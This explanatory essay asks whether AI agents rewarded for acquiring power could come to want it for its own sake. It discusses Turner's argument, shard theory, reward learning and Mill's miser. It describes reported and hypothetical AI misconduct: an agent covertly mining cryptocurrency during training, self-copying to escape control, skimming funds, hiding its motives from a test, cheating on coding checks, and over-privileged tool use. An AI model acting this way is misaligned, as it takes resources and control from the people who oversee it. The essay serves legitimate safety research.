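# Could an AI that seeks power as a means come to want it for its own sake?

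## Means, ends and power: the claim and its parts

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same means, because money, information, computing capacity and continued existence help with almost any goal. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have used it to explain why an AI with a harmless goal might still gather resources or resist shutdown. In that explanation, the AI wants power only as a means to its goal. The traditional arguments mostly do not consider whether an AI that is repeatedly rewarded for acquiring power in pursuit of other goals might come to want power for its own sake.

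A terminal goal, which some writers call a "final goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists fun and delicious food among the things people want for their own sake, and plastic among the things they make only because it is useful. Instrumental convergence occurs when the same means serves many different ends. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the companion, gives the example of drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel eventually.

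The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) applied the idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The systems would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot's goal doesn't include survival, but it can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown scores very badly by its own measure. A robot clever enough to see this would try to prevent shutdown. It would also try to steal resources, because matter, energy, space and time are useful for chess, as they are for nearly everything else.

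Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its name and standard wording. It holds that some instrumental values are convergent, in that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that people feel and sometimes resist. Almost everyone has good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to fill one out. On the classic argument, an AI would seek power in the same way, because doing so serves its other goals. Whether training could turn this into something closer to an appetite is a separate question.

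### How far the classic argument reaches

Later work stated instrumental convergence mathematically. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) that in certain model environments where shutdown is possible, most reward functions (the rules that score an agent's results) make it optimal to keep options open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model. An agent's utility function gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws the function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other and rules no function out. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with a randomly drawn function is more likely than not to pursue it.

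A small example shows why having more options does well under this definition. Suppose one position lets an agent reach only outcome A, while another lets it choose among A, B and C. If agents' preferences are random, two in three will prefer the second position, and those whose favourite is A will be indifferent. Most real choices are less tidy, and Tarsney finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals. He concludes that the thesis has some truth but may predict rather little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

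An agent also won't necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would help with many of his goals but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks the leading arguments fail to show that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. A terminal desire for power would partly close the gap between usefulness and pursuit, because an agent that had one would pursue power even when it was of little use. But the agent might well have other desires too, and these could restrain it as Thorstad's values restrain him.

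Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers it a real possibility that AIs will come to value some kinds of power intrinsically, because that power was useful at first and seeking it was then reinforced. (Reinforcement changes a system during training so that behaviour that was just rewarded becomes more likely.) Hardening is a convenient name for this change from means to end. Carlsmith adds that the claim differs in structure from the classic argument. The classic argument applies to nearly any goal, so it doesn't require knowing what an AI wants. A claim about hardening is a specific hypothesis about which motivations training produces, so only evidence about how motivations form can support it.

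### Three things called power

In the widest sense, power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Carlsmith includes freedom, resources, survival, self-improvement, security, social influence and protection from modification. We need to separate three parts of power to ask what an AI might want for its own sake.

Power can mean three things. The first is resources, such as money, energy and computing capacity. The second is freedom from interference, which an agent has when nobody can switch it off, retrain it or block its plans. The third is dominance, meaning power over others or more power than others have. An agent can have a large amount of power without dominance, because dominance requires somebody else. For example, a machine alone in a galaxy could have unlimited resources and complete freedom from interference without dominating anyone.

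Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, divide power differently. Their "resource control power" covers both valuable goods and the ability to direct other agents. They distinguish it from "goal robust power", which is being well placed to reach a given goal whatever happens; a traveller with taxi money has more of it than one who depends on the bus. They think a goal-directed AI would predictably seek robustness, but find it much less clear whether it would seek control over the resources humanity depends on. One of their own examples also suggests that someone can want goods without wanting command over people. They say the overwhelming majority of people would take an easy $10 million, but many would actively avoid becoming president of the United States.

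An AI could also end up dominating people without wanting to. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text from Omohundro's website, lists domination, along with trade, manipulation, theft and murder, as a way to get resources that others have. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects a superintelligence to prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, because such plans are more reliable. Such an AI would put itself above people without caring about its position, so domineering behaviour is weak evidence of a desire for dominance.

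### Four steps that can fail separately

The most worrying version of the claim, an AI that wants to rule and that nobody can buy off, is a chain:

1. Training rewards actions that acquire or keep power.
2. Those rewards leave the AI with a desire for power itself.
3. What it desires is dominance.
4. No offer that people would find acceptable could satisfy it.

Any of these steps can fail, even if the ones before it hold. Some tasks give an AI no good reason to seek power. In Carlsmith's example of a coding task due in ten minutes, hacking into extra compute might help in principle but take too long to be worth it. If training does reward gaining power, the AI may retain only a skill at getting what a task requires. An AI that does come to want power itself may want servers, or want people to leave it alone, without caring about its rank. And a desire for dominance might be weak or easy to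 satisfy.

The four steps together are therefore less likely than any one of them. If each had, for illustration, a 70 per cent chance given the earlier ones, all four would have about a 24 per cent chance. But the last step doesn't depend on the one about dominance, because an AI that wanted unlimited resources and didn't care about rank could also ask for more than anyone would give. An AI could also be dangerous even if some of the steps failed. Bostrom's agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi has no desire for power as such, but in many situations it would still have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, including people.

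### The agent with spare servers

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run large data analyses, and the agent has a budget and can rent computing capacity. Jobs sometimes crash or overrun. During training, runs finished more often when the agent had rented somewhat more capacity than it needed, so training reinforced renting extra. Alex Turner uses a similar example, an AI that tends to reserve extra compute "just in case".

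As long as jobs keep arriving, an agent that values capacity for the sake of the jobs and one that values it for its own sake will both rent a reserve, so nobody can tell from the renting which motive an agent has. Turner makes the same point about training. The motive developers want and the one they fear both lead to power-seeking actions, so rewarding those actions might strengthen either.

Now the last job finishes. The company tells the agent, credibly, that no more are coming, and the lease on the spare servers is up for renewal. If the desire was instrumental, the agent lets the lease lapse, since the servers now cost money and do nothing for it. If the desire was terminal, the agent has a reason to renew, and perhaps to rent more. What else it does would depend on the kind of power it wants. An agent attached to resources keeps the machines. One attached to freedom from interference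 might move a copy of itself to servers that the company can't reach. An agent that wants dominance would look at what others have, and might outbid a rival for capacity that the agent itself has no use for, so that the rival must ask it for access.

This is the devaluation test, which comes from experiments on animal learning. The experimenter removes or satisfies the end and sees whether the agent still pursues the means. The test relies on the companion's principle that, in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful.

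The test is hard to run cleanly. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck the count and rule out ever smaller chances of a mistake, if this had no downside and it had nothing better to do. It would appear to want resources for their own sake, though it would want them only as a means. A good test therefore has to give the agent a reason to give up the means and leave it no further use for them, including being ready for a job that might yet turn up. Even then, an agent may renew the lease out of something more like habit than desire. An agent that wants capacity for its own sake might also give up the servers, because it cares more about something else or because it has noticed the test and prefers to hide what it wants.

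### Why the answer matters for deals

Some researchers have proposed that developers make deals with misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what their developers intended. The developer would offer the AI something it wants in return for cooperation, disclosure or not attempting a takeover. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a central example in which the developer donates money to a foundation that looks after the AI's interests. In exchange, the AI reveals how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research and reports the security holes it knows of. "Schemers" are AIs that hide misaligned goals from their developers in order to gain power later. The proposal works best with schemers whose wants people can meet without giving up very much.

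So what developers can offer the agent with the servers depends on what it wants. If it wants capacity only as a means, they can try offering the end directly. If it wants capacity for its own sake, they might offer a fixed amount, but they would have to work out how much is enough. If it wants to be above the people it is bargaining with, giving it what it wants could mean giving up what the deal was supposed to protect. Some wants may be unacceptable under any deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of an early AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over digital minds.

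There are three main views on whether power stays a means. Turner argues that training on ordinary tasks has a decent chance of producing what he calls intrinsic power-seeking, in which an AI seeks power without any further plan that the power serves. Others expect a capable planner to keep treating power as a means and to drop it when it stops being useful. The writer gwern, in a comment on Turner's forum post *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, sees no real difference between the two cases, because buying a little spare compute is prudent in the same way as buying insurance, whatever goes on inside the agent. There is a separate dispute about whether an AI that valued power for its own sake would want to be above others or only to have plenty.

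## The case that training turns power into an end

Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking requires ordinary work in which gaining a little power often helps, and a training process that strengthens whatever led to success, but it doesn't require an AI that plots. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, sets it out in six premises. The first five concern what developers will train AIs to do and how the AIs will go about it. The last concerns what the AIs end up wanting, and the argument depends mostly on it.

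### Six premises

The argument starts from the prediction, now largely fulfilled, that people will set up AI systems to work autonomously and reliably. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of how agents exploit loopholes in multi-step tasks, describes reinforcement learning as the typical way to improve models' reasoning and use of tools. In this training, each attempt at a task receives a score, called the reward, and reinforcement depends on that score.

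Turner then assumes that this process will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and that these behaviours will generalise to situations the training didn't include. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a test of this with a different behaviour, cheating on coding problems. After training that rewarded cheating in tasks with tools, two models also cheated on problems without tools. Ordinary coding training had much less effect. On one set of problems, whose tests conflict with the instructions, one model cheated 52 per cent of the time after the training that rewarded cheating and 0.5 per cent after ordinary training. For the other model, the figures were 13 and 6.4 per cent. So a behaviour can spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded, but the cheating mostly had to be rewarded first.

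So it matters whether ordinary work rewards gaining power. Turner's third premise is that many tasks involve gaining it. This is easy to accept if power is defined broadly, since a research agent needs compute, a trading agent needs capital and almost any agent needs permissions. But the power is often small and temporary, and the developer may provide it in advance. An agent that starts each task with a fixed budget and every password it needs has little reason to seek more.

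The fourth premise is that AIs will complete tasks by seeking power, and the fifth is that training will repeatedly reinforce them for doing so. For both to hold, an AI has to seek power at least occasionally during training, and the attempts in which it does have to score better than those in which it doesn't.

The final premise is that the circuits strengthened in this way will prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, not only for the user's benefit. Turner calls this likely in his essay, but in the shorter forum version he gives it only "a decent chance" and weakens the conclusion to match. The weaker wording is easier to defend because, even if the other premises are true, training might leave the AI with only a skill at gaining power.

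An AI could also come to value power as an end without wanting it for itself. The servers were in the company's account while the agent with the spare servers was in training, so it might come to want the company to have plenty of servers. That would be wasteful but hardly a bid for independence. However, being able to use the servers itself helped the agent in every task, so a desire for its own access fits the training just as well.

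### How a means could gain a pull of its own

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how rewards turn into values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from CHAI, a research centre on human-compatible AI, credits the theory to Quintin Pope and Turner. They proposed that human values are influences on decisions, which they call shards. Past rewards build these shards, and particular situations activate them. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward system responds, and a process called credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. This builds a "friendship shard", which pushes the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

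David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, explains how rewards can reinforce means as well as ends. A baby happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue, and the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever computations the brain was running just before, including the one that made the baby reach for a bright red disc. If crying then brings another lollipop within reach, the crying is strengthened too, even though it isn't rewarding in itself. Random twitches in the same half-minute are also strengthened, but useful means keep getting stronger because they precede rewards more reliably.

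The agent with the servers likewise rents extra capacity before it succeeds at data analysis, simulations and model training, though its reasons differ for each job. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that when training covers many tasks, every task could reinforce thoughts of reward, while each specialised skill is reinforced only by its own task. Thoughts about acquiring capacity could be reinforced in the same way. This is probably the best reason to expect that a general habit of acquisition would stop depending on the particular reasons that first produced it.

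Unlike Bostrom's planner, which seeks power wherever power serves its goal, a power shard would activate only in some situations. The agent might grab servers whenever a rental page came up and otherwise ignore them. The agent's other values might also override the shard. Udell expects that in a capable agent the larger shards will bargain with one another and work around simple ones that get in their way. His example is a person who turns down their best law school offer because going there would make them more of an egotist. An AI with well-developed other values might likewise avoid situations that strengthen its desire for power, unless that desire had itself become one of the larger shards.

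Udell writes that the attempt is "probably not going to pan out", although he thinks rival accounts of learned values have little support either. He also admits that the theory has no good explanation for why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age.

### Why the aim might not be reward

Turner (2022) argues that trained agents mostly won't want reward. If they did, power would remain a means to reward, and there would be no need for training to instill a separate desire for power. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward, and he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default.

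Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the behaviour that led to the presses, which was noticing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more inclined to press buttons, and its training hasn't reinforced wanting that. On this view, a reward changes the agent, and what the agent wants afterwards depends on which thoughts and actions came before the reward.

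Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about many other things. Power could therefore become an end, but this argument doesn't favour power over the other candidates, since finishing the job accompanies reward more closely than holding spare servers does.

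In a later defence of the essay, Turner concedes he had overlooked that language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen reward-directed thoughts from the start, and he now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The concession may help his argument about power, since language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about power, and further training wouldn't have to create the idea of acquiring it.

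### Value passed back along a path

A simple learning rule shows how a means can acquire value from an end. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, keeps a table with a number V(s) for each state s, which estimates how much reward will follow from there. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′ and receives reward r, the method applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

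The bracketed term measures how far off the old estimate was. The learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct, and the discount γ makes later reward count for less. In this example, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0. In each episode, the agent goes from "start" to "holding compute" and then finishes the job, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

In the first episode, the step to holding compute brings no reward and leads to a state whose value is still 0, so V(start) stays at 0. Finishing the job then raises V(holding compute) to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second episode, V(start) becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, and V(holding compute) becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Holding compute has never itself brought a reward, but an agent that moves towards states with high values will now move towards it.

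Then the job disappears, and holding compute leads to nothing:

| Episode | Reward at the end | V(holding compute) | V(start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.281 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.183 |

V(start) rises at first, because the agent updates it from the old value of holding compute before reaching the point where the reward is missing. Both values then fall towards zero. If the developer instead freezes the table after the second episode, the value of holding compute stays at 0.75 and V(start) at 0.225, and the agent keeps acquiring compute however often it goes unrewarded. A neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, correspond to the table, and freezing them likewise preserves what training put there.

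But an outdated value estimate isn't quite a new desire, because V is a forecast of reward. The frozen agent resembles someone who wrongly believes that compute will lead to reward.

The value of a means can also get into the reward itself, and then continued learning won't remove it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People choose partly by what they expect to happen next, but a common learning method assumes that they judge only what the stretch contains. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data comparing single steps, this mismatch makes the learned reward equal to the value function plus a constant, so useful means earn reward as if they were ends.

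The paper's toy example has three states. A common state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental state gives −1, and a terminal state gives a large reward, after which the agent returns to the common state and usually waits there a long time. If the terminal reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes about 102 steps and yields a total reward of 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward function wrongly assigns +1 to the instrumental state. Under that function, staying there yields 1 per step, while completing rounds yields about 0.21. The agent therefore stays there forever and never reaches the terminal state, and its true reward is −1 per step.

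That paper is about means that people value, such as eating vegetables for health. For an agent to learn to seek power this way, the people who judge its work would have to favour runs that leave it with more money or access because they expect these to be useful later. That seems possible, and power fits the example in one respect, since an agent can keep holding servers indefinitely, whereas it can finish a given job only once. But the severe result comes from a deliberately simple environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work.

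### What carries over to language models

Developers mostly train language models without a table of each state's value. Some methods use a second network to estimate values during training, but the finished model doesn't use it. Turner's 2022 essay contrasts real agents with a table-based method that spreads value through every state. Given enough updates, that method would lead an agent to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents don't explore everything, so he thinks they aren't guaranteed to do this.

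His essay deals mainly with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly. In a simple version, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose the agent with the servers tries a job eight times and rents spare capacity in four of them. Three of those four attempts succeed, compared with one of the four without spare capacity. Since half of all the attempts succeed, each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. The total is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1 for renting and −1 for not renting, so the update makes renting more likely. If two attempts had succeeded in each group, both totals would have been zero and the update would have favoured neither choice.

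So a later reward can still strengthen a means, as in the table. But the model doesn't store a separate value for holding compute. The update acts on whatever computation led the model to rent compute. If that computation was "this job may overrun, so rent", the update strengthens that reasoning, and the model still treats compute as a means.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, describes one way a model could stop reasoning about why it gathers resources. At first the model gathers them because it works out each time that they would help it be a good assistant. This reasoning takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model comes to gather resources without considering their purpose. People may do something similar with money. The account is plausible if resources nearly always help. If they often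 don't, the reasoning improves the model's score by helping it decide when to stop, so training would tend to keep it.

Once an agent stops reasoning about why it needs capacity, its habit of renting more could also be a reflex. An agent with a reflex rents from the usual page when it appears, while one that wants capacity would look for another supplier if the page failed to load. Turner's argument, at least in its more alarming version, requires an agent closer to the one that wants capacity. Experiments on small trained agents that collect keys to open chests give more direct evidence on how far a learned means can displace the goal it served.

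### From skimming to self-copying

Turner describes two degrees of intrinsic power-seeking. In the weak case, the AI buys slightly more compute than it needs and negotiates so aggressively that it damages relationships. While making money online for its user, it moves a little of the money into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner calls this behavior annoying and wasteful but not dangerous, and more of a statistical bias than a plan. Apart from the Bitcoin transfer, each decision could be an innocent mistake.

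In the strong case, the AI copies itself to other machines "just in case" something happens to its original weights. In its written reasoning, it might explain that the current setup could be interrupted and that a backup would help it serve the user. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. The AI might sincerely regard itself as loyal, and might even care about people in some sense, while it keeps taking more power. Asking it about its motives would then be of limited use, and asking another AI to review its actions might be too, if the reviewer had picked up the same tendency.

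Going from buying extra capacity to secretly copying itself is a large step for an AI. Training may have rewarded ordinary purchases of capacity thousands of times, whereas developers would presumably try to prevent secret copying. The step also requires the learned tendency to extend from "more servers for this job" to "more security for me", and the six premises don't establish how often that happens.

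A real incident somewhat resembles the weak case. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the developers of an AI agent called ROME, describes a cloud firewall flagging suspicious traffic from their training servers. The developers matched the alerts to reinforcement learning episodes in which the agent was running code. It had opened a hidden connection from a cloud machine to an outside address and used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks.

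The mining is good evidence that an agent in training can take resources without instruction, but weaker evidence about why. The developers describe the events as "instrumental side effects", but the mining didn't help with the task and wasn't obviously instrumental to anything else. The agent might have been trying out things it had learned from its training text, where mining is a common use for spare processors. The mining would support Turner only if it came from past reinforcement for acquiring resources, and the logs record only the agent's actions.

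### The parallel with flattery and the two predictions

To support the argument, Turner hypothesizes that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their beliefs, arises by the same six steps. In his account, people train AIs to give answers they approve of, flattery earns approval on many tasks, the AI easily discovers flattery by chance, and repeated reinforcement leaves it with a tendency to flatter as well as to answer.

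The parallel with sycophancy makes the argument less strange, but the existence of sycophantic chatbots gives only moderate support to the claim about power. When raters like flattery, training rewards the flattering answer directly, whereas acquiring spare servers brings no reward until a job succeeds. On Turner's account, flattery should therefore be easier to instil than a desire for power.

Turner also predicts that agentic systems will be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in situations unlike those in training, but in ways that don't seem to belong to any larger plan. He admits that both predictions are imprecise. He applies them to systems built within three years, so that he can't excuse a failed prediction by saying that it hasn't come true yet. His essay dates from late 2024, so that period ends in late 2027.

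*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added short instructions to 76 written scenarios about instrumental behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or self-replicating. One version told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its goal first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other required openness and compliance with human overrides. One version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour in 81.69 per cent of its answers under the first instructions and 2.82 per cent under the second.

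The model was easy to steer towards power, but just as easy to steer away from it. Turner's prediction is comparative, so testing it would require equally forceful instructions towards unrelated goals, such as brevity or tidiness, to see whether the model adopts power more readily. In Hoscilowicz's results, the gap between the two instructions at the larger model size was 78.87 points with instruction training and only 34.65 without it. The model therefore seems to have been obeying the prompt more than revealing an existing desire for power.

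Agents' choice of tools is closer to the other prediction. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that, in simulated settings, agents built on many mainstream models choose tools with more authority than a task needs, even when a weaker one is available. This resembles Turner's weak case. But *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, traces such choices to several causes. One is that a model treats a request about several items as needing a tool with access to all of them, when it could have used a narrow tool several times.

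If the agents wanted authority, telling them which tools carried more of it shouldn't make them choose those tools less often. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this with 544 scenarios and eight models. Labels showing each tool's privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, about half, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the standard ones had been tried. An agent that wanted to finish the job and hadn't paid attention to how much authority it was using would behave this way. The over-privileged choices that remained could reflect a learned bias of Turner's kind or, equally, poor judgement. gwern thinks both predictions have already come true, and that any flexible, intelligent agent would fulfil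 them.

### Why rewards may miss the motive

Turner thinks conventional feedback will struggle to train this danger away. Developers can reward outcomes, such as code passing its tests, or methods, such as writing code that looks good to a reviewer. Neither kind of reward separates the two motives for renting spare servers when both lead to the same actions. The calculation in the example with eight attempts used only actions and scores, so its result would be the same for either motive.

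Penalising all power-seeking wouldn't solve this, because users want agents that can get what they need for a job. Turner therefore wants feedback that differs between the two motives. He is interested in "computational supervision", which would base the reward on activity inside the model, but he leaves the details for later.

The argument holds as long as wanting power as a means and wanting it for its own sake lead to the same behaviour in training. Developers can design training so that they don't. For example, if some training runs continue after the last job and the agent loses points for every server it keeps, an agent that holds on to servers will score worse than one that gives them up. Penalising unneeded power does seem to affect behaviour. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports that additional training focused on privilege significantly reduced the unnecessary use of powerful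 tools. An agent might still learn restraint only in the kinds of situations that the training covered, or only where it expects somebody to check. But rewards for outcomes can in principle favour one motive over the other, provided that training includes cases where the motives lead to different behaviour.

### Odds from the AI Goals Forecast

Few people have estimated how likely this is. *AI Goals Forecast* gives estimates for Agent-3, a fictional AI from the AI 2027 scenario, which can do the work of a human research engineer. Kokotajlo sorts its possible goals into groups, such as the written specification, what the developers intended, and reward itself. One group consists of "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals", which Agent-3 would pursue as ends. Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that this group would feature prominently in a true account of what drives Agent-3. Thomas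 Larsen and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario with him, gave 80 and 50 per cent respectively.

These odds cover a whole group of goals, including a desire for power, curiosity, an aversion to repetition and any other proxy that went along with reward in training. An AI trained on thousands of computer games, for example, might want to raise any score counter it sees. The odds for power alone must be lower, and the forecast doesn't give them. The groups also overlap, so Agent-3 could want resources for their own sake and still care about its written instructions.

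Kokotajlo also lists arguments against this view. Convergent means are rather specific compared with all the other proxies an AI might learn. The goals that developers intend would also have earned high reward in training, so the AI might learn those instead. The three forecasters disagreed most about reward, one of the six groups of goals, giving it 50, 5 and 20 per cent. They describe themselves as extremely uncertain.

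They disagreed even more about weighted compromises, in which an AI balances several goals against one another, giving them 40, 90 and 80 per cent. But each gave 80 or 90 per cent to "if-else" compromises, in which an AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal elsewhere. Kokotajlo's account of how means become ends allows for if-else compromises, because in it subgoals become terminal in a widening set of circumstances. In one variant, the AI favours keeping its options open unless doing so obviously conflicts with its official goals. Such an AI would give up the spare servers when the company plainly told it to, but keep them whenever the instructions were unclear.

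## What the love of money shows about people

Money is the usual example of a means that people come to want for its own sake. If this really happens, hardening occurs in at least one kind of mind that learns from rewards, and human cases may show what it depends on. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account in *Utilitarianism* (1861), while defending the claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end.

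### Mill on money, power and fame

People also want things other than happiness for their own sake, such as virtue, which seems to contradict Mill's claim. Mill agreed that they do, but he answered that something can begin as a means to happiness and become part of it, and he used money as his example. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people want it "in and for itself". They often want to have it more than they want to spend it, and their desire to have it keeps growing as their desires for the things it could buy fade.

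That last observation comes close to a devaluation test. An old man who no longer cares about travel, good food or company has lost most of his reasons for having money, so if he wanted it only for those things, he should now want less. Mill thought such people often want more, but he relied on his general knowledge of human nature and gave no particular cases. People whose appetites fade with age may also grow more afraid of illness and poverty, and money protects against both.

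Mill explained the change by association. Money accompanies the satisfaction of so many desires that people come to find it pleasant in itself, and then just having it makes them happy. The agent with the spare servers is in a similar position, since extra capacity comes before success in every kind of job.

Mill thought that people come to love power and fame much as they come to love money, except that power and fame also bring some immediate pleasure that at least seems to belong to them naturally. He still believed that the main attraction of power was the help it gives with everything else. But if people enjoy power from the start, it was never purely a means for them, and their love of it may not have developed from wanting it as one. According to Schultheiss and Koellner (2021), who review research on implicit motives, power-motivated people take pleasure in having an impact on others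 and dominating them. A miser is therefore better evidence than a tyrant that a means can become an end, because people aren't born wanting money.

Mill also distinguished desire from habit, accepting that people sometimes keep doing out of habit what they no longer desire for itself. A miser could therefore love his money or merely continue to save. A large gift would delight the first kind of miser but do little for the second, who is only in the habit of saving.

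Mill thought that the process that produces misers also produces people who love virtue for its own sake, and that life would be much worse without this process. If training can turn means into ends, an AI that first reported honestly because doing so earned reward might likewise come to value honest reporting for its own sake.

### What survives the philosophers' objections

Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, pointed out that Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Money is neither, so it can't literally be a part of happiness. Sidgwick thought Mill was writing loosely for general readers when he called it one. He thought Mill meant that money can give pleasure in a new way, when a miser enjoys knowing that he has it, without any thought of spending it.

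G. E. Moore was much harsher. In "Hedonism", a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked whether Mill thought the actual coins were in a person's mind and were part of that person's pleasant feelings. Moore argued that Mill had confused what people desire with what is desirable, and so had broken down the distinction between means and ends on which Mill's own theory depended.

If Sidgwick and Moore are right, their objections undermine Mill's proof that happiness is the only good, but not his observation about misers. Moore uses that observation against him, since people who want money for itself are a counterexample to the claim that people want only pleasure. Sidgwick's reading changes the psychology slightly, because his miser may still want money as a means to the pleasure of owning it. A drug that made him feel rich might satisfy him, but a miser who wanted the money itself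 would refuse the drug. Neither miser would trade the money for the things it buys.

John Skorupski's article "Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)" in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2005) offers a more sympathetic interpretation. On this account, Mill meant that people want the object itself because they think of it as enjoyable. Generous people take pleasure in the prospect of giving, but they don't give in order to get that pleasure. A miser who wanted money in this way would turn down the drug.

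### Motives that outlive their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned the observation into a general principle. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but continue without them, as a grown tree no longer lives off its seed. He disagreed with Freud and others who traced every adult interest back to a few instincts. He drew on Robert Woodworth, who had suggested that the steps people take to satisfy hunger or fear can become interesting in their own right. Woodworth thought that a reward might start an activity, but that the activity would run freely only once it had a drive of its own (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019).

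In several of Allport's cases, the original reason for the behaviour had gone, which is what a devaluation test requires. Most of them also have a simpler explanation:

| Case | What had ended | What continued | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miser who learned thrift in poverty | The poverty | Hoarding, which grew stronger over the years | Insurance against future need |
| A businessman who had long been secure | The need for income | Work that ruined his health and sometimes his finances | Status, or enjoyment of the work |
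| A sailor who became a wealthy banker | The need to earn a living at sea | A longing for the sea | He may always have enjoyed it |
| Factory workers on special incentives | The incentives | The faster pace of work | Habit |
| Rats that learned a task while hungry | The hunger | The task, often even when they were full | Habit |
| Rats with an irritant on their ears | Any visible irritation | Frequent scratching, a month after the start | Habit |

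The businessman is the most persuasive human case, because he sacrifices a lot for something he no longer needs. But Allport describes a type he expected readers to recognise, and doesn't identify an actual person or say how common such people are.

The hungry-rat example comes from a real experiment and is the closest to a devaluation test. It shows that a learned action can continue after the need that first prompted it is gone, but it doesn't show that a full rat wants anything. An experimenter could test for wanting by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the rat looks for another.

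### Would such motives fade?

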